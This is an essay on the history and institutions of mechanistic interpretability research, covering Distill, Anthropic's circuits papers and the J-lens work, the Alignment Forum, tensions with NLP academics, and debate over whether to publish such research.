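The name "mechanistic interpretability" came out of this thread, though *Zoom In* does not announce a field by that name. Its closing note on contributions says that in 2018 Olah began trying to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the term to this phrase and to the thread generally, and report that Olah has confirmed more than once that he coined it to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods.

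The distinction made sense in 2020, when interpretability mostly meant interpreting image classifiers and the dominant method was saliency mapping. A saliency map highlights the pixels that influenced a network's answer but doesn't show how the network turned them into that answer. Mechanistic interpretability aimed to explain that process. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), another article in the thread, compared a neural network to a compiled program, with the weights as its assembly instructions.

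The name "mechanistic interpretability" fitted less well once its users turned to language models. Researchers in that field had been looking inside networks for years, and saliency had never dominated their work, so "mechanistic" marked much less of a contrast. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how the word shifted from a claim about causes to a label for almost any study of a model's internals, and then for a social group. Anthropic's later papers spread the name far more widely than Distill had. Students could still use it to work out what to search for and whom to write to, even after it had stopped marking the distinction for which Olah invented it.

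### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced the hiatus in an essay drafted by Olah, Greydanus, Nick Cammarata and Janelle Tam. They wrote that Distill had started as an adapter between traditional and online publishing, and that they no longer believed in the theory behind it.

The first was that Distill's status as a journal did not win its authors much credit. More liberal institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and more conservative ones were still not persuaded. This was a large retreat from 2018, when the editors had described making unusual work legitimate as one of the main things the journal did for researchers. The essay gives no data for the change of view, only the editors' impression after four years. Their earlier figures do not settle the matter either. Distill papers averaged 23 citations in 2018, which would have put the journal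 in the top 2% by that measure, but those citations came from other researchers, and the question was whether universities and employers gave authors credit.

The second reason was that authors lacked time and the unusual combination of scientific and design skill that a Distill article demands, while they already had places to publish. The evidence for this is better. The prize attracted 59 submissions when the journal had published 12 papers, so plenty of people were explaining machine learning in other forms. Oderinwale agrees, and thinks each article needed a subject specialist, a web developer and a visualization expert. Oderinwale also blames the team for not making its methods easier to copy, which would make the shortage of skills partly Distill's fault.

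Distill's essay lists four ways the editors thought the journal had done some good: it mentored authors and potential authors, it provided a template that many people used for work published elsewhere, individuals involved in it produced excellent articles, and it gave authors encouragement and a community. None of these requires a journal, and the editors argued that running one interfered with them.

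Mentoring conflicted most clearly with editing. A good mentor picks a few people with similar interests and helps them early, whereas an editor gets whoever submits, usually after the foundations of the article are set. The editor then had to accept or reject work they had championed for weeks, which both sides found difficult. If the help was substantial, the author often offered co-authorship. That would have been fair for tens of hours of work, but a co-author cannot judge the article independently. Under its rules, Distill assigned such cases to an outside "acting editor", but the editors still worried about looking bad because critics already complained about how many articles had editors as authors.

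The editors defended publishing their own articles, arguing that few people were excited enough about interactive explanation to put in the hours, so naturally many of them were editors. The complaints still led them to hold back several of their own articles that they believed would have been valuable to readers. They concluded that if a structure made a public good look corrupt, there was probably something wrong with the structure. They make a convincing case that holding back these articles was a waste, but a less convincing one for self-publishing as the remedy, since an editor's personal website avoids the appearance of favouritism only because nobody expects it to be impartial.

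They accepted that a shared venue had one real advantage, its neutrality. Distill articles usually had several authors, often from different institutions, and an article on one lab's blog would look like that lab's work. But they thought a standalone website could do the same job, and pointed to David Ha, who had published articles that way with Distill's template. For most papers they now favoured self-publication, with review arranged separately. In their experience, reviewers of an ordinary paper had little reason to hurry or care, while the people who commented on a much-debated paper about adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) put in orders of magnitude more effort, because their comments would appear as scientific contributions in their own right.

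Several volunteers had burned out, which the editors attributed to conflicting goals as well as long hours. The editors wanted to mentor people but also had to reject them, and they held themselves to a standard they could not meet, with no clear limit on what they owed an author. Reviews had become as slow as a typical journal's, and the editors were no longer sure the result was worth the wait.

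Finally, the editors feared that a half-hearted Distill was doing harm, because its existence might discourage other people from starting something similar and running it better. This fear was reasonable in 2021, but the years since have given it little support. In 2025, Oderinwale still saw no successor to Distill. That suggests that too few people were able and willing to do the work, as the editors' second argument implies, though the journal's reputation may have kept discouraging imitators after it stopped. The editors also considered handing the journal over, but decided that it was too idiosyncratic and preferred to preserve it as it was.

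### Which functions Distill served

Distill set out to give researchers credit, and its editors said this was what it did worst. But credit in universities differed from credit among interpretability researchers. A conservative department may have ignored *Zoom In*, but LessWrong readers praised it for laying the groundwork for a real field.

Distill was much better at making work easier to start. Its template and notebooks reached people the editors never met. Mentoring helped each person more but reached far fewer people, and the journal had too few mentors for its authors. The Circuits thread provided some of the same help with less effort. Anyone could copy its seven tests, and a newcomer could get a small project by asking in a chat channel.

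The journal as a whole did little to point people to problems. Its articles range from Gaussian processes to graph neural networks, and only about a third of them concern what goes on inside trained networks. Oderinwale nevertheless judges that interpretability researchers were among its main beneficiaries. The Circuits thread is probably the reason, since it named one network, proposed a unit of work and invited other people to join in.

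The thread was also common knowledge to some extent, in that some readers knew that others were reading it too, though this function is the hardest to observe. The journal's guide put the readership of its articles in the tens of thousands, but most of those readers came for one explanation of one method and had no reason to wonder who else had read it. The few dozen people who did wonder were in #circuits, where everyone could see that the others were reading the same articles, or at OpenAI, which many of them had left by the time of Distill's hiatus. Dynamically Typed's *ML Research links*, a newsletter item mourning the journal, mentions that a lot of the people behind Circuits had joined a new company called Anthropic, where they soon began a thread of their own.

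## Anthropic's Transformer Circuits thread

Distill was on hiatus by the time the former Circuits researchers were ready to publish on transformers. Anthropic's team explains on the thread's home page that it would previously have submitted to Distill, but decided to follow David Ha, who makes a website for a research project. Anthropic's site has published new work ever since. It lists the Distill thread as its first entry, so a newcomer sees one programme of research that began in March 2020.

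Leaving Distill also meant doing without editors who could turn an article down. Anthropic's researchers decide what goes on their own site. The company pays them, so the thread doesn't depend on volunteers, whose exhaustion helped to close Distill. Anthropic can also assign far more people to a paper. The thread's main methods paper of March 2025 had 27 authors, including Olah and Carter, while *Zoom In* had six.

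### What the thread publishes

The long papers resemble Distill's articles, with interactive diagrams and no page limit. The July 2026 paper has at least 88 figures, and its appendices explain how to implement the method and how to test whether your own implementation works. A conference paper of nine or ten pages would have little room for this.

A conference would probably reject the informal notes because they contain opinions rather than results. In *Interpretability Dreams* (May 2023), the team described the future work it hoped its current research would support. *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024) gives reasons why qualitative evidence may matter more in interpretability than in other fields. Notes like these show students which questions the team considers important more directly than a list of finished papers does.

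Anthropic posted exercises and videos on 17 December 2021, five days before the first paper. The exercises are about how a network's individual parameters can implement an algorithm, and the team called the videos "very rough informal talks". Both lower the threshold for joining, in Granovetter's sense. The team also put PySvelte, which connects Python to interactive web diagrams, on GitHub. It published only a description of Garcon, its tooling for studying large models, which helps mainly readers who have large models and engineers of their own.

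The *Circuits Updates* are the thread's shortest items. Anthropic called them monthly in September 2025, but its feed lists 19 editions for the 38 months from May 2023 to June 2026, with none between late November 2025 and 1 June 2026. Some entries are early versions of future papers. Others are minor points that the team shares because it will probably never write a paper about them.

One item in the June 2026 edition came from Anthropic's fellows programme. A sparse autoencoder usually reads a model's activations one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations to interpret. The fellows averaged the activations over each conversation turn and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. One test conversation included a wrong answer, 95, to a puzzle asking for the highest number below 100 without a 9 (the correct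 answer is 88). The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new one's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

The fellows asked one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge the results. It preferred the new features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time using the new features, compared with 95% using the ordinary ones. The fellows used Qwen-2.5-7B, which anyone can download, so outsiders can check these figures.

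The team also used the updates to revisit earlier work, including that of other researchers. In the September 2024 update, it investigated "successor heads", which others had described in 2023. In July 2025, Olah rewrote the argument of the thread's first paper in terms of features, which the team could not extract when it wrote the original.

Like *Zoom In*, the updates come with a warning not to rely on them too heavily, but some readers act on the thread's informal posts within days. Anthropic posted a preliminary note on crosscoders, sparse autoencoders that read several layers or models at once, on 25 October 2024. GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, lists an open-source replication dated 27 October.

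### Induction heads

The thread's first paper analyzed very small transformers. *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, from March 2022, explored the hypothesis that components called induction heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to better predict later parts.

An attention head lets a transformer bring information from earlier positions in a text to the current one, and an induction head uses this to continue patterns. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later repeats the word "Mrs". A head in an earlier layer has marked each word with the word before it, so "Okafor" carries a mark for "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head finds the word with that mark, "Okafor", and makes it more likely to come next. This takes two heads in successive layers, so an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot do it.

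The team measured in-context learning by comparing a model's error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th. Early in training, this gap widened abruptly, in the same short period when induction heads formed. One-layer models showed no such jump. When the team changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, the jump came earlier. In small models without the usual layers of neurons, deleting the heads damaged in-context learning. The team acknowledged that its evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

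The finding spread partly because induction heads are easy to look for. A researcher feeds a model the same string of random tokens twice. Because the tokens are random, a head that attends from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first must be matching patterns. This test works on GPT-2, an old model that anyone can run on a laptop. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues found induction heads in the circuit that the smallest version of GPT-2 uses to predict who receives something in a sentence about two people.

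The hypothesis itself has held up less well. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied prompts that give a model a few worked examples of a task, and found that another kind of head mattered more than induction heads, especially in larger models. By then researchers shared a name and a test for induction heads, so they could argue about how much these heads explained without first having to agree on what they were.

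### Circuit tracing

On 27 March 2025, Anthropic published a paper describing a method for tracing the steps a model takes on a single prompt, and a second paper applying that method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models.

The method starts by training a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates what a layer of neurons computes using sparse, more readable features. Researchers then run one prompt through the model with the transcoder in place of the neurons. They hold the attention patterns fixed and add correction terms for the transcoder's errors, so that the output matches the original model's on that prompt. With these parts fixed, each feature acts on later ones linearly. If feature s has activation a_s and the weight from s to a later feature t is w_st, then s contributes a_s × w_st to the input of t. Researchers draw these contributions as arrows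 between features and remove the weak arrows.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the attribution graph goes through features for Texas before it reaches Austin. The team tested this by replacing the Texas features in the real model with California features, and the answer changed to Sacramento.

Circuit tracing is much harder to try than the test for induction heads because someone has to train the transcoders first. Neuronpedia, a free website for exploring the internals of models, removed much of this obstacle. According to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, Neuronpedia released its code on 31 March 2025 and began its first collaboration with Anthropic, Circuit Tracer, in June. Anthropic's fellows had written an open-source library that draws circuit graphs for models anyone can download. In August, Neuronpedia announced a joint effort on circuits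 by interpretability organizations.

Freezing the attention patterns also meant the graphs could not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Anthropic published a way to explain this in July 2025. Nine months later, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reported circuit tracing with attention on Neuronpedia, alongside projects by Neuronpedia's users.

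Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested the circuit-tracing method in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Its researchers chose a computation that earlier work had already explained, and described their results as consistent with Anthropic's. That is a sensible first test, but agreement on a simple case is weak evidence that the method works on a long chain of reasoning in a commercial model.

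A more troubling problem is that a transcoder learns to reproduce a layer's output using few features, and the way that uses the fewest may not be how the model does it. The graph would then show a plausible computation that the model never performed. Anthropic published a toy example of such "unfaithfulness" in August 2025. In February 2026, a post also listed on GreaterWrong argued that training cross-layer transcoders, the type Anthropic had used, rewards unfaithful circuits. Comparing the substitute's outputs with the model's does not catch this, so researchers have to intervene on the model itself, as Anthropic did with Texas.

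### The paper of July 2026

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain has many specialised processes and a small shared space whose contents are available for reasoning and speech. Gurnee and colleagues claim that language models have something that plays a similar role, but they take no position on whether a model experiences anything.

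Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which finds words that a model is ready to say even if it isn't about to say them. Let h_ℓ,t be the model's internal state at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ its state at the last layer and the same or a later token t′. The lens for layer ℓ is the matrix

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

which records how a small change at layer ℓ shifts the final states, averaged over token positions and 1,000 prompts. A single prompt would mix a general readiness to say "spider" with whatever "spider" was doing in that text, and averaging removes most of the latter. To read a state h_ℓ, a researcher computes

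softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and W_U the matrix that turns final states into scores for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this becomes the logit lens, an older method that treats a middle layer as if it were the last one.

Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the states they can build by combining a few of these word directions at a time. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They could also swap its contents. In an example from The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, the model had to work out how many legs an animal has, and its answer changed from 8 to 6 after the team replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model.

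Other people could use the lens almost immediately. Anthropic released reference code, and Neuronpedia covered the method four days after the paper came out. One user posted *jspace lenses*, ready-made lenses for five open models, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Neuronpedia announced an improved version in October.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had received an advance draft of the paper. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he reported a replication with two of his students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They averaged over only 25 prompts, and a coding agent with access to the paper did much of the work "pretty well". They replicated what Nanda considered the core claims, though some effects were weaker or less clean than in Claude.

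Experiments on multi-step reasoning went worse. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model has to get from champagne to France and then to Paris. If it does this in two steps, swapping "France" for another country in the middle layers should redirect the answer better than swapping "Paris" directly. This happened in Claude, but in Qwen swapping the final answer always worked better, possibly because the questions were too easy or because France and Paris are so closely related inside the model. The poetry and arithmetic results, which were among those Nanda had found most convincing in Claude, did not replicate either. He thought a mistake by his team or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failures.

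In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), a self-described beginner compared the J-lens with the logit lens on two small GPT-2 models by how highly each ranked the next word. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of one model and at 22 of 23 in the other. It also did worse at predicting words further ahead, which it should be good at. This is weak evidence against Gurnee and colleagues' paper, since the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 and they had said they did not know whether smaller models have such a workspace. But it is a useful warning to anyone trying the J-lens on a small model.

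Other researchers have found the lens more reliable for reading a model than for changing it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes experiments on Minerva-7B in which deleting a "false" direction made 3 of 25 answers worse. The test was small, and 18 of the 25 prompts were of one type, but Nanda had expected a similar result. The lens only approximates a concept's direction, so an intervention also pushes the model along the error in that approximation.

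Two groups also worked on the theory. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows that most of the signal comes from a minority of token pairs, and proposes using only the strongest pairs. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) explains that the lens favours directions that grow through the layers and act consistently across contexts. Such a direction may account for almost none or almost all of the variation in a model's activations, so a word's place in the J-space does not show how much of the computation it represents.

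### One company's choices

Without Anthropic, researchers might still have reached many of the thread's topics, but it is very unlikely that three groups would have written about averaged Jacobians between August and October 2026. They found the subject through the thread, and the code made it easy to start.

This influence also spreads one company's priorities widely. Since October 2025, the thread's larger papers have mostly concerned Claude's introspection, its representations of emotion and its ability to put internal states into words. These may well be good questions, but they are also about Anthropic's own product, and every author of the July paper lists Anthropic as their affiliation. In 2021, the team wrote that it might add collaborations with other institutions to the site, but outsiders have mostly taken part through the fellowship or by building on finished work elsewhere.

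Anthropic doesn't let outsiders download Claude. They can look for induction heads or fit a J-lens on open models, but they can't examine Claude's internals to check a claim about how it composes poetry or does arithmetic. When Nanda's team failed to reproduce such a finding in Qwen, they couldn't repeat the experiment on Claude to find out whether they had made a mistake, Qwen was too weak, or the original result was wrong.

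*Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (2026), an article by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, predicts that the July paper will never go through peer review. Hoel complains that the paper is too big for a critic to answer in good time, and that its publicity makes it hard to tell research from a press release. He also argues that the J-lens finds whatever a model is ready to report, and that it is no surprise that this information also turns up in reasoning. He concludes that the workspace may be little more than reportability under a grander name. Gurnee and colleagues' swap experiments partly answer this objection by showing that the model uses the information. They do not show that the comparison with the brain adds anything, and Nanda declined to judge that claim.

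Anthropic did arrange its own review, inviting commentary from Nanda, four researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious, and Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe the process unusually clearly in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers in May and June, and the paper changed partly as a result.

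In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that Anthropic had not shown "ignition", the sudden, all-or-none way in which information enters the human workspace. Later analyses found that when a prompt is ambiguous, the early layers keep both readings while the J-space soon settles on one. Dehaene and Naccache also doubted that a workspace could hold about 25 concepts, since most estimates for human working memory are three or four. The later analyses suggested that the 25 words amount to only about six coherent ideas.

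Few journals get this much from their reviewers. But Anthropic chose the commentators and could have published the paper whatever they wrote, whereas Distill's reviewers could reject a submission. Dehaene and Naccache, who call the finding a landmark, also have a stake in it because the paper supports their own theory. Anthropic also published comments and replications by outside researchers with *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022, but its short updates come with neither, so readers have to judge those for themselves.

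## The Alignment Forum, chat groups and the academics they missed

Readers of Anthropic's thread couldn't publish their own work there, so they posted it on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and a few chat servers. Posting was quick and free, but most of the academics who had been studying the insides of language models since 2016 didn't know that people were sharing interpretability work there.

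### Who decides what the Forum shows

The LessWrong team announced a trial version of the Alignment Forum in July 2018 and launched it on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *AI Alignment Forum*. The Alignment Forum and LessWrong run on the same code and database. Every post on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, so the Forum is in effect a selection of LessWrong posts for specialists.

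The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, written around August 2021, puts membership at 50 to 100 people. Members can post and comment without review, and can promote anyone's LessWrong post or comment to the Forum. Everyone else can post on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes their post, or submit to the Forum directly. A direct submission appears on LessWrong immediately. The administrators then have three days to accept it or to reject it with at least a sentence of explanation, and meanwhile they watch the reaction on LessWrong. They will probably accept a post that several members are already discussing.

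Readers vote on posts on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong shows a combined score and a separate score from Forum members, while the Forum shows only its members' score. A post that is popular with LessWrong's large general readership can therefore look unremarkable to specialists on the Forum.

The team argued that immediate publication, ratings from many readers and shareable links would serve a young field better than journals. As a rule of thumb, people could post anything they would say to a colleague in the lab. The administrators also wanted members to trust that everything on the Forum was worth reading, even if that meant missing some good work.

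The Alignment Forum nearly missed some interpretability research. Peter Hase, a doctoral student who studied interpretability at UNC Chapel Hill, applied for membership twice in 2020 and heard nothing. In April 2021 he and Owen Shen, who was already a member, posted a long review of the field on the Forum. Hase had started the review, but as a non-member he could not answer comments on it, so Shen did. Hase's third application also got no reply. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, Hase (2021) wrote that the Forum had effectively been closed to the public for more than six months, and that he had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference.

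An administrator apologised and blamed a bug for Hase's trouble with the comments. The team had never meant to answer applications, only to consult them when deciding whom to invite, and it thought of members as curators rather than authors. When he set up the Forum, the administrator said, almost every researcher he consulted had refused to take part in an open one, because open forums are usually bad. He also conceded that the team might have a blind spot about interpretability, because researchers in that field could publish in ordinary computer science journals and he saw little of their work.

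In the LessWrong thread *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum?*, a moderator said that before one event he went through the old applications and approved three or four. People could also get in by writing comments that members promoted, by attending certain events, or by being "someone whose name I recognize" for good alignment work. This suited people who already knew the moderators, but few academics in computational linguistics knew them.

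The administrator gave Hase one other reason for tying the Forum to LessWrong. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed because too few people checked them, and many of the researchers he most wanted already read LessWrong. He thought the Forum would never have reached critical mass alone. Nobody can test this, but Granovetter's model makes it plausible, since a site that starts with an existing readership already has enough people to meet most newcomers' thresholds for joining. The drawback was that newcomers had to enter through a site about rationality, and Hase did not want his review to appear only there because he had an academic audience.

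Hase got some of what he asked for when the Forum opened direct submissions in August 2021, a few months after his complaint. The administrator had objected that a queue leaves authors waiting without feedback, but the Forum avoids that problem by posting each submission on LessWrong in the meantime. The Forum's advice to newcomers changed more slowly. Its *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* recommends four introductory series of posts on alignment, and a reader complained in the comments that it had nothing on interpretability.

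### Chat groups and training programmes

Saphra and Wiegreffe name a reading group on Discord and a Slack workspace for open-source mechanistic work among the main channels of the early field. Members of a reading group know that the others have read the same paper, which makes the paper a public signal, in Morris and Shin's sense, within the group. But search engines don't index Discord and Slack conversations, so a linguist looking for related work could not find them by searching.

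Some members also sorted the literature for others. Alice Rigg skimmed about 4,000 titles of papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference, and shared a spreadsheet of the ones relevant to interpretability "so you dont have to". She had searched for words such as "mechanistic", "sparse" and "sae" (sparse autoencoder), but "explainability", a common academic word for related work, was still on her list of terms to search. Her search shows how a community's vocabulary can determine which papers its members see.

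Chat servers also help people find collaborators. The organisers of *Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon 4*, held over a weekend in June 2026, told participants to form teams on their interpretability server and submit projects on itch.io. Offline, societies at several elite universities introduced students to interpretability and the risks of AI over free meals.

The most important training programme was MATS, which started in 2021 and brought many people into the field from outside machine learning. It pairs newcomers with mentors. In the summer of 2024 its scholars spent ten weeks in Berkeley researching interpretability and other subjects, and one of them later co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. Besides passing on papers, MATS gave people time, supervision and colleagues, all of which a field needs to reach critical mass.

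### From a forum post to a standard tool

In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist posted *interpreting GPT* on LessWrong to share an observation about GPT-2, having "not seen [it] made elsewhere". The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers. After the last one, it multiplies its internal state, a list of 1,600 numbers, by a fixed matrix to get a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. nostalgebraist applied the same step to the states in the middle layers. This method is called the logit lens, written softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)) in the notation of the J-lens, where W_U is the fixed matrix and h_ℓ is the state at layer ℓ. The results often make sense. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gives "oreceptor" in the middle layers, which would make "autoreceptor", and then the correct "oregressive" in later layers.

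nostalgebraist first concluded that GPT-2 throws its input away after one layer, because every later state looked much more like the output. Two commenters suggested comparing each layer with the input as well. The new plots showed that the model preserved some words much better than others, especially the rare word "plasma", which it later had to repeat. nostalgebraist added the plots to the post, credited both commenters and wrote that they arguably cleared up some of the original confusion. A journal referee might have made the same suggestion, but only after the author had found a journal.

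The post came with a notebook, so any reader could rerun the experiment in a browser. A second notebook, in May 2021, extended the method to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. More than 60 later posts and comments on the forums link to the original, including a May 2022 application to MATS and at least eight posts from 2026.

The method had a weakness that nostalgebraist had seen from the start. A model could rotate its internal state at every layer without changing its answers, and the lens would then produce nonsense. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the lens did fail on other models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Its authors' remedy was to train a correction for each layer, a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ, so that

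softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. They turned this into a software package, whose documentation, *Tuned Lens*, explains the method to users. Anthropic's J-lens of July 2026 belongs to the same family, and researchers still use the plain logit lens as the baseline for newer methods.

The post led to a paper that established where the method failed, but only after about two and a half years. In the meantime, some people no doubt used the method on models for which it didn't work. Credit was also uneven. Later papers cite nostalgebraist by pseudonym, but a teaching page from Bau Lab, a university research group, credits the method to "an anonymous blog post".

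### Forum, preprint and conference

The table compares the forums with two kinds of meeting and with arXiv, where most machine learning researchers post papers before or instead of peer review. The workshop dates come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026).

| Channel | Time until people can read or hear it | Who filters | Credit | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
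| LessWrong and Alignment Forum | At once on LessWrong, up to three days for the Forum | Voters, and 50 to 100 members | Votes and links, but research databases leave it out | The author can rewrite it at any time |
| arXiv | Usually a few working days | Moderators, without peer review | Other papers can cite it easily | Every version stays available |
| Workshop (ICML 2026) | Five weeks to a decision, nine to the event | Volunteer reviewers | A talk or poster, but no formal publication | No official proceedings |
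| Main conference, such as NeurIPS | About four months to a decision, seven to the event | Several reviewers for each paper | Counts when universities and companies hire | Published proceedings |

Publishing quickly mattered most for work like the logit lens, which readers could check in a few minutes. Slow review adds less to such work than to a long argument that only a few specialists can follow. Peer review also doesn't guarantee a settled answer. Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024 gave competing explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network, both in peer-reviewed papers.

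The forums' clearest disadvantage was that nobody had a duty to check posts against earlier work. A conference reviewer is supposed to ask how a paper differs from what others have done, and can hold it back until the answer is satisfactory. A forum commenter who happens to know the literature may mention it, but in 2021 the people who knew the most about language models' internals were not reading those discussions.

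### Two communities with one subject

When Olah and his colleagues moved from images to language in 2021, they entered a field that was already organised. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar since 2016. Their BlackboxNLP workshop, founded in 2018, was immediately among the most popular workshops at any meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and in 2020 the association gave interpretability its own track at its main conference.

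Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the NLP side, call the split a historical accident. People drawn to interpretability by worries about dangerous AI posted their work on the forums, and may have taken the academics' silence there as a lack of interest. But each group had its own obvious place to look, and many of the academics didn't know about the posts.

The split also changed the meaning of "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses:

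- **Narrow technical:** research that explains a network's behaviour by causal mechanisms inside it. The work on induction heads qualifies.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, even if nobody tests whether the model uses what it finds.
- **Narrow cultural:** anything that comes from the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever the method.
- **Broad cultural:** any research on AI interpretability, especially of language models.

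Some researchers want an even stricter definition than the first, requiring an explanation to trace the whole path from input to output. Most early mechanistic work would fail it, including the work on induction heads. By contrast, Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide avoided a strict definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. Oddly, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper he credited with it. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes.

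Two groups had also patched activations in neural networks before that paper, in 2020. This is one of several cases in which the newcomers rediscovered or misattributed an existing idea. Steering a model by adding a direction to its internal state uses the same kind of arithmetic that NLP researchers had applied to words since 2013, when they found that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". NLP researchers were also working on sparse representations by 2018, years before the forums took up sparse autoencoders. In 2023 Jacob Andreas, a language researcher at MIT, joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

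Newcomers risked the most by missing the earlier work on probing. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states to find out whether those states carry some piece of information, such as whether a word is a noun. By 2019, NLP researchers had learned that a probe can succeed by learning the task itself. As a result, some probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers responded with baselines and simpler probes. Anyone who took up probing without knowing this could publish a result that reflected the probe rather than the model.

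The complaints became public in 2023. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper on controlling language models didn't engage with about five years of work on its subject. Others wrote that particular results were "not new". The criticism was fair on attribution, but not all of the work repeated earlier results. NLP researchers had already described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour, while the work on induction heads explained how two heads work together, and Saphra and Wiegreffe report that it excited their own community. They also credit the mechanistic community with much of the current growth in interpretability research, and with the energy and money that came with it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka add that the community's defenders claimed deeper insight from their detailed explanations of mechanisms, but this is an argument about quality and doesn't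 excuse failing to cite earlier work on the same finding.

### Whether to publish at all

Some people on the forums also avoided academic venues because they feared that interpretability would help companies build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe.

The fear had a concrete example in H3, short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos", a language model design proposed in December 2022 that replaces most of the attention. Attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length, n², while H3's grows with n log n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens therefore multiplies attention's computation by 10,000 and H3's by about 170. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that the designers of H3 had said they were inspired by Anthropic's paper on induction heads. The designers of Hyena, a later model that built on H3, had said the same.

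H3 was one of the reasons Hobbhahn and Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They concluded that the answer depends on how much a piece of work helps safety compared with how much it helps make AI more powerful. They recommended showing risky work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They also asked others in the field for their views.

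Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that with "magic coordination powers" he would create a large interpretability community that shared everything internally and nothing with the outside world. Lucius Bushnaq wanted at least some preparation for secrecy, such as honour-based agreements, because he thought that real understanding of language models would probably lead to big improvements in them. Another commenter admired Anthropic's transformer papers but expected that publishing them had done harm, and preferred invitation-only workshops.

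Nanda disagreed. He wanted a large field with many academics and thought secrecy would badly damage it. He argued that if a project would be harmful to publish, its author should usually have picked a different one. He told beginners to stop worrying, because a first project without a mentor was unlikely to produce good research, let alone a breakthrough in AI. Stephen Casper, then at MIT, thought the question was too narrow, because many kinds of basic research carry the same risk and other safety methods were changing commercial AI much more.

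The two sides disagreed mainly about whether understanding a model helps people improve it more than it helps people control it. Past cases did little to settle this. Chan noted in the discussion of H3 that other designers had credited interpretability before, but that as far as he knew none of their ideas had lasted in the best models. Hobbhahn and Chan had already warned against taking comfort from this. Interpretability may have done little to make AI more powerful only because it did not yet work very well, in which case it had done little for safety either.

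Soares's proposal would have made the academic split permanent, since a closed community would have had to exclude NLP researchers along with everyone else. The field opened up instead. Anthropic released working code with its July 2026 paper, and the researchers who once relied on invitations now hold workshops at the largest machine learning conferences.

### Attempts to bring them together

*Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers* (Hase and Shen, 2021) was the first serious attempt on the Forum to bring academic interpretability work to readers who seldom saw it. Hase could not discuss the review there. The post reached a score of 142, which was respectable for the site, but it was a one-off effort by two students, and the complaints of 2023 suggest that it changed few people's reading habits.

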